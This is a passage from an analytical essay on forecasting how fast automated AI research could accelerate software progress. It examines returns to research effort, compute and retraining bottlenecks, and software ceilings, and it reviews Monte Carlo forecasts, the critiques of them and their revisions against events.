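Every estimate of r describes a part of the solution space that people have already searched. The central estimates range from about 0.3 for the whole US economy to 1.89 for language models, with chess at 0.83 and computer vision at 1.26. Some of this variation comes from differences in how r was measured, but nobody has shown that r is a constant that would also hold for designs no one has tried.

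Future AI systems might be better than people at judging which experiments are worth running, which would make each unit of research labour more productive. But thousands of copies of one system might have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower λ. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress nears its limits, but they calculate 17 months by assuming that r stays where it is while software becomes several hundred times better.

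A slow decline in λ − β would be enough to change the outcome. Suppose it starts at 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but falls by 0.05 with every doubling. The first three doublings take only about three days longer in total than their method predicts, so a company tracking its own progress would see no sign of the decline. If r stayed constant, software quality would reach infinity after about 19 months. With the decline, it is 256 times its starting level by then. Progress is 3.3 times as fast as at the beginning, and it slows down from that point on.

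## Allowing for compute, waiting time and ceilings

In their 17-month calculation, Chan and colleagues let the number of AI researchers grow and assume that nothing else slows them down: experiments never wait for computers, a better model is ready as soon as someone has the idea for it, no task needs a person, and software can always improve further. Dropping any of these assumptions adds at least one number to the equation, and most of these numbers are unknown.

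### More researchers on the same computers

AI systems that do research need computing power to run and more for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate bottlenecks and adds a third use, training the next model. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run millions of AI researchers and have too few chips left to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing power became half as expensive relative to researchers' wages, a company would use 2^σ times as much of it per researcher, or four times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0, the company would keep the same ratio, just as a taxi firm wouldn't buy a second car for each driver when cars became cheaper.

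Now suppose the company spends equal amounts on researchers (L) and on computing power for experiments (K), and measure both relative to today. The usual formula for its total research effort is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows how much the effort grows if AI multiplies the number of researchers while K stays at 1.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
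|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the limit is (1 ÷ s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), where s is the share of the research budget spent on computing power. In an online discussion, Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which makes s about 0.59. With that share, unlimited AI labour could increase research effort tenfold only if σ were at least 0.81.

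### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and checked how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

In their first version, computing power itself is the input that might replace researchers. It became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

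In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as expected if extra staff couldn't replace experiments. The estimate in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

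Whitfill and Wu also work out when software progress would keep accelerating on fixed computing power. In the notation of the standard model, the conditions are:

- if σ is above 1: λ > β
- if σ is exactly 1: labour's share of the budget × λ > β
- if σ is below 1: β < 0

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Their two estimates for the same companies therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible.

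Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. Whitfill also accepted in the online discussion that σ may change over time. An explosion would involve far more labour per computer than any company had in the years they studied.

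For many purposes, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is above 1. With σ at 0.89 and OpenAI's budget share, research effort cannot exceed about 84 times today's level. Acceleration would eventually end, but a government worried about a tenfold speed-up could still face one before then.

### Whether experiments can shrink

One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that it also makes the largest models better. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the company can run twice as many experiments at that quality. But it will also train a better flagship model, and an experiment on a model close to the new flagship will need as much compute as one close to the old flagship did.

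Smaller experiments therefore help only if their results carry over to large models. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000 and it can run a thousand times as many experiments. However large x is, it affects whether progress accelerates only if it keeps rising, because the company already benefits from its current value. When σ is close to zero, research effort can grow tenfold only if useful experiments shrink to a tenth of their present size.

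Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and think more research could improve the method. However, small runs can badly understate the value of a design like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data. The rate at which x can rise is still unknown, so any value for it is a guess.

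A forecast that covers several years also can't hold computing power fixed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips to estimate that the world's stock of these chips doubles in about a year. If a company's research computing grew at that rate, it would quadruple in two years, and so would every limit in the table's last column. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the extra computing power helps only if the company doesn't also use its new chips to train larger models.

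### Work that has to be done in order

Even with plenty of computers, some steps in research have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to think of changes, make them and test them, probably several times over. Ho and Whitfill noted that the standard equation has no such limit.

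Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once:

useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that can proceed in parallel)

Better tools raise the second quantity. Examples include software that lets AI agents divide up a project and share their results, and a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once. If this limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

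The 17-month calculation uses an r of 1.39. In the standard model, even with r above 1, progress would slow down once the limit took effect unless each doubling of software quality raised the limit by at least 65%.

Trammell's limit has two sources. Every experiment includes some computations that must run one after another, and adding chips doesn't speed these up, though using faster chips does. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of professional work would, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. Trammell thinks copies of one model are currently too alike, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.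 AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and complete records of their experiments.

Trammell writes that how fast the limit rises has "barely been studied". He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. His argument shows that r alone can't establish an explosion, but without such results a forecaster can't use it to work out how much time to add.

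### Training the next model

Forecasters know more about training runs, which last three months or more, because companies can time them. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens if every generation of AI models needs such a run.

In the note's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. When retraining is included, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, or they would take up a growing share of each round. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

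Retraining has a greater effect when progress accelerates quickly. Chan and colleagues' values imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. Retraining would raise that to 3.6, so progress would take about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

The delay is much longer if AI takes over the research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought's second model covers this case and starts with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. The table shows how many months it takes for software quality to reach infinity in the model.

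| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Both models assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. After ten halvings, a 100-day run would take less than two and a half hours. Runs can get this short only if the company can spread the computation over many chips, and Forethought accepts that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. The calculation therefore needs the length of the shortest useful run (the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis), which is unknown.

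Companies already have a reason to keep runs short. A participant in a discussion published by Epoch AI explains that a run goes faster the later it starts, because algorithms and computers improve in the meantime. If a run would take twelve months today and efficiency doubles every month, a company that waits three months needs only six weeks for the run and finishes after four and a half months.

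Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill write that some of these improvements take a day to make and test. On this basis, they consider it conceivable that AI progress could reach about 100 times its recent speed, with a doubling every day. They cite an estimate that selected past improvements of this kind each helped a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training would have. A thirtyfold gain is about five doublings, whereas in the 17-month calculation progress becomes ten times as fast only after eight and a half. AI researchers might find many more such improvements, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this approach can improve models.

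Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that there are possible ways around both retraining and compute-intensive experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that these obstacles make an explosion impossible, but forecasting its speed also requires knowing how effective the workarounds are.

### Tasks that people still have to do

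Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the limit that the remaining human work sets. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies this to science. Making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65%. For research to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least 90% of the original work, even if it does its part instantly.

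That sounds like a firm bound, but it assumes that every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, a company can do more of what AI does well and less of the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where α is the automated share of tasks and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10 if σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law, but 100,000 if σ is 0.8. Knowing the automated share is therefore not enough.

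The limit also moves as AI learns to do more tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, as when better AI helps to design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result, provided AI takes them over fast enough. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

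For software alone, Tadepalli's condition on capability gives the minimum rate of automation needed. If r is 1.39 and σ is 0.5, each doubling of software quality has to remove at least 22% of the tasks that only people can still do, or 39% if σ is 0. Companies could track this, but Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay difficult and how much they will delay the rest.

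Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Training on answers a computer can check already gets around this in mathematics and programming, but it may work less well in subjects like biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment. Forethought looked for data shortages that would stop an explosion from accelerating and found none convincing.

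### The distance to the limits of software

The equation also needs a ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that training could become about a trillion times more efficient, or 12 factors of ten, with a range from 9 to 15.

The estimate starts with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, which gives the first five factors of ten. Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 factors of ten for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, they could learn from much better material, and their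 brains evolved through blind search under biological constraints.

The twelve factors of ten are only an estimate of the limits of software. The total would fall to ten if the first AI able to automate research needed only 10²⁷ operations. More than half of the total is the allowance for improving on the brain, which is a judgement about designs that nobody has seen.

Even so, the estimate helps show which forecasts are likely to fit below the ceiling. In the 17-month calculation, software improves about 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast. That is less than three factors of ten, so the ceiling could be a million times lower than Forethought's central estimate and still allow it. In a slow acceleration, with β at 1 and r below about 1.08, software would have to improve by more than 12 factors of ten before progress became ten times as fast, and it would probably reach its limits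 first.

Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit. The speed of an explosion depends more on the level at which r starts to fall than on the ceiling, and that level can't be worked out from the ceiling.

Forethought's limit for computer chips is better supported. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. If each operation erases about ten bits, chips could become roughly three million times more energy-efficient than they are now. No design that erases bits can beat this, although reversible computing, which avoids erasing them, might. But the limit is too far above current efficiency to help forecast the next few years.

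### What a forecaster can rule out

Epoch AI judges that the bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough" to prevent very fast improvement once AI research is automated. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but not a measurement. The values of σ, the growth of x and the software ceiling all depend on what kinds of improvement remain to be found, so estimates of them are also guesses about the unexplored solution space.

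A company can, however, measure the length of a training run without knowing what the next design will be. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that training time and limited computing power now make a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely. The jump could take Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" only if improvements that need no new training run were enough to produce superintelligence.

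Over longer periods, the same measurement rules out much less. At three months per run, eight generations fit into the two years that a government needs to set up its inspectorate. For software to improve 370-fold in that time, each generation would have to be about 2.1 times as good as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a sixfold yearly improvement, at which software already becomes about 1.6 times as good every three months.

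## Combining the estimates into a probability forecast

Most inputs to a forecast of an intelligence explosion are ranges. Putting the middle of each range into an equation gives a single answer, such as Chan and colleagues' 17 months, but doesn't show how likely other answers are. Forecasters therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it happens.

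### From ranges to a probability

If each input has only a few possible values, a forecaster can work through every combination by hand. Suppose the forecaster uses the standard model to estimate the time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast. The first doubling of software quality might take 3, 4.5 or 9 months, and λ − β might be −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. The forecaster considers all twelve combinations equally likely.

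| First doubling | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0.4 | λ − β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | never | 40 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 4.5 months | never | 60 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 9 months | never | 121 months | 33 months | 21 months |

Progress becomes ten times as fast within two years in five of the twelve cases, so a government that needs two years to set up its inspectorate has a 42% chance of being too late. This risk would not be visible from a single calculation. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and the average λ − β of 0.25, the equation gives 25 months, which would seem to leave the government just enough time.

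The 42% also depends on which values the forecaster allows. Removing the −0.2 column would raise it to 56% without any new measurement. The calculation treats the two inputs as independent, but an error in the measured rate of software progress would affect both.

### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a larger simulation of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, as in the standard model, computing power stays fixed and AI labour grows with software quality. The simulation draws three inputs:

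- how much faster software progress becomes when the company starts using these systems;
- the returns to research effort, r;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

The forecast is expressed in years of AI progress at the recent pace, where one year corresponds to roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

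The forecast assumes that only half of recent progress came from software, and the rest from growing computing power. With computing power fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as it has recently, on average, to fit three years of progress into one, and twenty times as fast to fit in ten. The table shows how large the initial speed-up would have to be in a simplified version of the model, where r stays constant, β is 1 and software has no ceiling.

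| r | Initial speed-up needed for 3 years of progress in one | For 10 years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18-fold | 2,600-fold |
| 1 | 6-fold | 20-fold |
| 1.3 | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |

If r is 1.3, a speed-up that is just large enough for three years of progress is almost large enough for ten, because the later doublings take so little time. If r is 0.7, ten years of progress is almost impossible. The 20% figure therefore depends heavily on whether r stays above 1 and whether software can improve by a factor of ten billion. Davidson thinks r could easily start below 1, and that even if it doesn't, there is a good chance it would fall below 1 during such a large improvement.

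The ceiling is the most speculative input, mainly because it includes Forethought's allowance of 4 to 10 factors of ten for improving on the human brain. This range combines guesses about separate improvements. For example, better data might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make it another 3 to 30 times more efficient.

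### What the percentages rest on

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic asked why the last factor should be 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics allow far more. The critic worried more broadly that a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation looks much better supported than its inputs are. Most people who want to know how fast an intelligence explosion would be won't read the paper closely. They are likely to remember the percentages and overestimate the evidence behind them.

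Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input in several ways. He had asked people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be, and he agreed that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the range in the simulation. He also added warnings about guesswork and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be. But he defended giving numbers, because an explicit model shows what the guesses imply and lets readers who disagree with a guess replace it and see what changes.

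Another reader soon did something like this, adding up the high-end guesses for the ceiling and getting 14 factors of ten. The paper's total was 12, later lowered to 10 to avoid counting some gains twice. Davidson accepted the correction and reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16. The chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of compressing more than ten years into one rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in under four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

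This exchange supports Davidson's case for explicit guesses, because nobody could have found the mistake if the paper had given only its conclusion. It also supports the critic, because the most dramatic outcomes turned out to depend on a guess about unexplored designs, and someone who remembers only "about 20%" can't know that. The three-year figure is more trustworthy than the ten-year one, at least as far as the ceiling is concerned.

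### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts earlier, while people still do most of the research, and lets computing power grow. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its model has several milestones, including:

- an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff;
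- a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so that the company no longer needs human researchers;
- superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Once AI has taken over the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments AI could write. Any more acceleration then comes mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

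To find out whether better taste could sustain an explosion without extra computing power, the group looks at the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI makes software research. It calculates how long each doubling of this speed-up takes compared with the one before. The answer depends on three estimates:

- how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do;
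- how quickly AI's taste improves;
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the group's earlier model, in which each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

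Growing computing power can still lead to superintelligence when each doubling takes longer than the last, but more slowly. With Lifland's inputs, AI gets from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26% of the simulations and in under three years in 43%.

### Setting the scale

The simulation also requires an estimate of how much AI has to improve before it counts as an automated coder. In December 2025, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons up to the length it thought an automated coder would need. This length was hard to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

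In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the scale. They prefer one that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. In a simplified version of their model,

months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

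where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time of the part above 1. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D, which gives 21 months from August 2026.

In this formula, raising U alone to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to the wait. The wait depends much more on today's uplift. It is 13 months if uplift is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 44 months if uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value. Better measurements of uplift would improve the forecast more than further debate about how to define an automated coder.

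The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on an index of AI capabilities, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have once it had an automated coder. Each forecaster then weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three forecasters had reached the same date separately.

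The August version also allows for the time needed to retrain models, which makes very fast explosions less likely. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its dates much closer after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, as the next section explains.

### A curve that hardly needs data

The group built this model partly to replace the one behind *AI 2027*, which titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had criticised at length. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argues that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the earlier model's result.

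The earlier model had two versions. One extrapolated METR's time horizon for 80% success, then 15 minutes, to the level of a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at ten years of human work. The first doubling took 4.5 months. Lifland and a second forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve goes to infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon.

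The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten working years, assuming AI does not help with research. The right-hand column uses titotal's example of an absurdly low starting point.

| Length of each doubling | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% shorter than the last | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | 37 months | 45 months |
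| 15% shorter than the last | 28 months | 30 months |

In the 10% row, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by only eight months. Changing the 10% to 5% delays it by 14 months. METR had measured the starting horizon, but the forecasters chose the 10% by judgement and gave it no range in the original model. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations with a constant doubling time took much longer.

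Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding several mistakes and offered a $500 reward, but they defended the accelerating curve. They think going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The group still rejects the description "bad", arguing that forecasters who don't build a model have to rely on intuition and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

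titotal would rather have a simple model with strong support, and advises people to make plans that work even if AI develops very differently from any forecast. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by another writer, praises the technical investigation but finds titotal far too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

titotal's criticism of the curve is correct, and a correction of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was about two years away. But the criticism doesn't show that the doubling time will stay constant. That is also an assumption, and it oddly implies that no AI would ever outperform people at tasks of every length.

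### Finding out what drives a model

Anyone with access to a model can repeat these checks. The nanosecond test replaces a measurement with a value that cannot be right. If the forecast barely changes, it depends little on that measurement, and the reader should judge the assumptions instead. The forecast may still be useful, because the assumptions may be good, but running thousands of simulations adds no evidence for them.

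The forecast depends heavily on the form of the equation. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points from 2019 to 2025, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with an exponential one, which delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster growth of recent years, with a doubling time of about four months, the forecast moved to 2030, so the choice of data also matters a great deal in this model.

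A forecaster can also test a model by running it backwards. The *AI 2027* model assumed that AI was speeding up research by about 10% in 2025. By titotal's calculation, the same equation implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A model that doesn't fit the recent past may still predict the future correctly, but the forecaster needs to explain why.

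It is also worth checking that the calculation uses the data. The second version of the *AI 2027* model began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The model's description included a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used it and instead drew the date from ranges set by the forecasters. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges. However, Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

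The forecasters had also guessed that the highest score the curve could reach was 2. They tried limits of 1.75 and 2.25, found little difference, and concluded that the limit wasn't important. But all three values are well above 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached human level. The test made the model look robust because it included only limits that barely changed the answer.

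### Allowing for the wrong model

Drawing inputs at random covers uncertainty about the inputs, but every run uses the same equations. To include uncertainty about the equations, a forecaster can give each model a weight, w, and average the probabilities:

probability = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

In the example with twelve combinations, the standard model gave a 42% chance that progress would become ten times as fast within two years. Suppose the forecaster gives that model a weight of 60% and gives the other 40% to a model in which a shortage of computing power prevents any tenfold speed-up. The probability falls to 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 0%, or 25%. Running more simulations would make the 42% more precise but would not help the forecaster choose the 60% weight.

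Forecasters often make this adjustment by judgement. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. In December 2025, Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The one-year chance rose only from 26% to 30%, because those effects take longer to build up. The judgement added after the simulation may therefore matter as much to a government as many of the inputs.

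Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, made similar corrections more explicitly. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead capped the time from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. To allow for unknown steps that have to happen in order, Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These numbers are guesses too, but others can see them and try different ones.

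A weighted average of several models covers only the possibilities that those models include. Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model the explosion matter more, at this stage, than evidence about the inputs. Davidson and Houlden's simulation and the AI Futures Model both have software improving smoothly, so averaging them would leave out the sudden insights that Yudkowsky expected. Kokotajlo has raised the possibility of including some chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. This would add such jumps to the simulation, but the forecaster would have to guess how often they happen and how large they are.

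## Checking a forecast against events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months and Davidson and Houlden's figure of 60% both count from when AI takes over AI research, which has not happened yet. Forecasts of when the explosion will start are easier to check, because each one also implies something about the months before it. The AI Futures Project has published forecasts of the start date since April 2025 and explained its changes to them.

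### Five forecasts in nineteen months

| Published | What it dates | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later | extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | a new model in place of the one behind *AI 2027* |
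| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | time horizons growing faster than expected |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | new estimates from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time it was published, the group's medians were later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had only been their most likely single year. The most likely year can still have much less than a 50% chance, so a 2027 without such an AI would not refute their forecast.

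The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons why the April forecast moved to earlier dates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. At a steady four-month doubling, the lower requirement alone makes the date about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total change. The revision therefore came partly from new measurements and partly from a new opinion about the time horizon an automated coder would need.

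The November revision is larger than the difference between the dates, because Kokotajlo now expects a superhuman AI researcher before the date he gave in April for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone.

If forecasters make full use of their evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. After the delay of December 2025, the group brought its dates closer three times in a row. Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the group reacts too slowly.

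### A four per cent event

The group's model also made a prediction that events have already tested. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues then read exactly that figure out of METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that progress had roughly doubled and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. (Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.)

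A forecaster can respond to such a surprise by shifting weight between models. Suppose this model had a weight of 80%, and the other 20% was on a model in which a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 40% chance. If that speed-up had a 4% chance under this model, the model's weight should fall to 29%. The size of the shift depends on the 1.7 being right. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or of 3, and by the same arithmetic AI's part would be 1.2 or 2.4.

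Lifland and colleagues kept their model and discarded the simulations that did not match the new figure. Among the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When a model assigns so little probability to what happened, its equations may be wrong and the remaining simulations may match by accident, so I would be cautious with that date.

When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again. Its simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most rely on a short run of recent data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement adds little evidence. The group has several hypotheses about why its model failed and has not settled on one.

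### Who did better in 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson made their predictions long enough ago that events have tested some of them. In 2023 a reviewer went through the roughly 700 pages of their debate and asked, for each of their side predictions, whether someone who had believed Yudkowsky or someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky did better on two questions. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky had called it mostly bogus. Hanson had also thought it slightly more likely that computer copies of scanned human brains would come before hand-coded AI.

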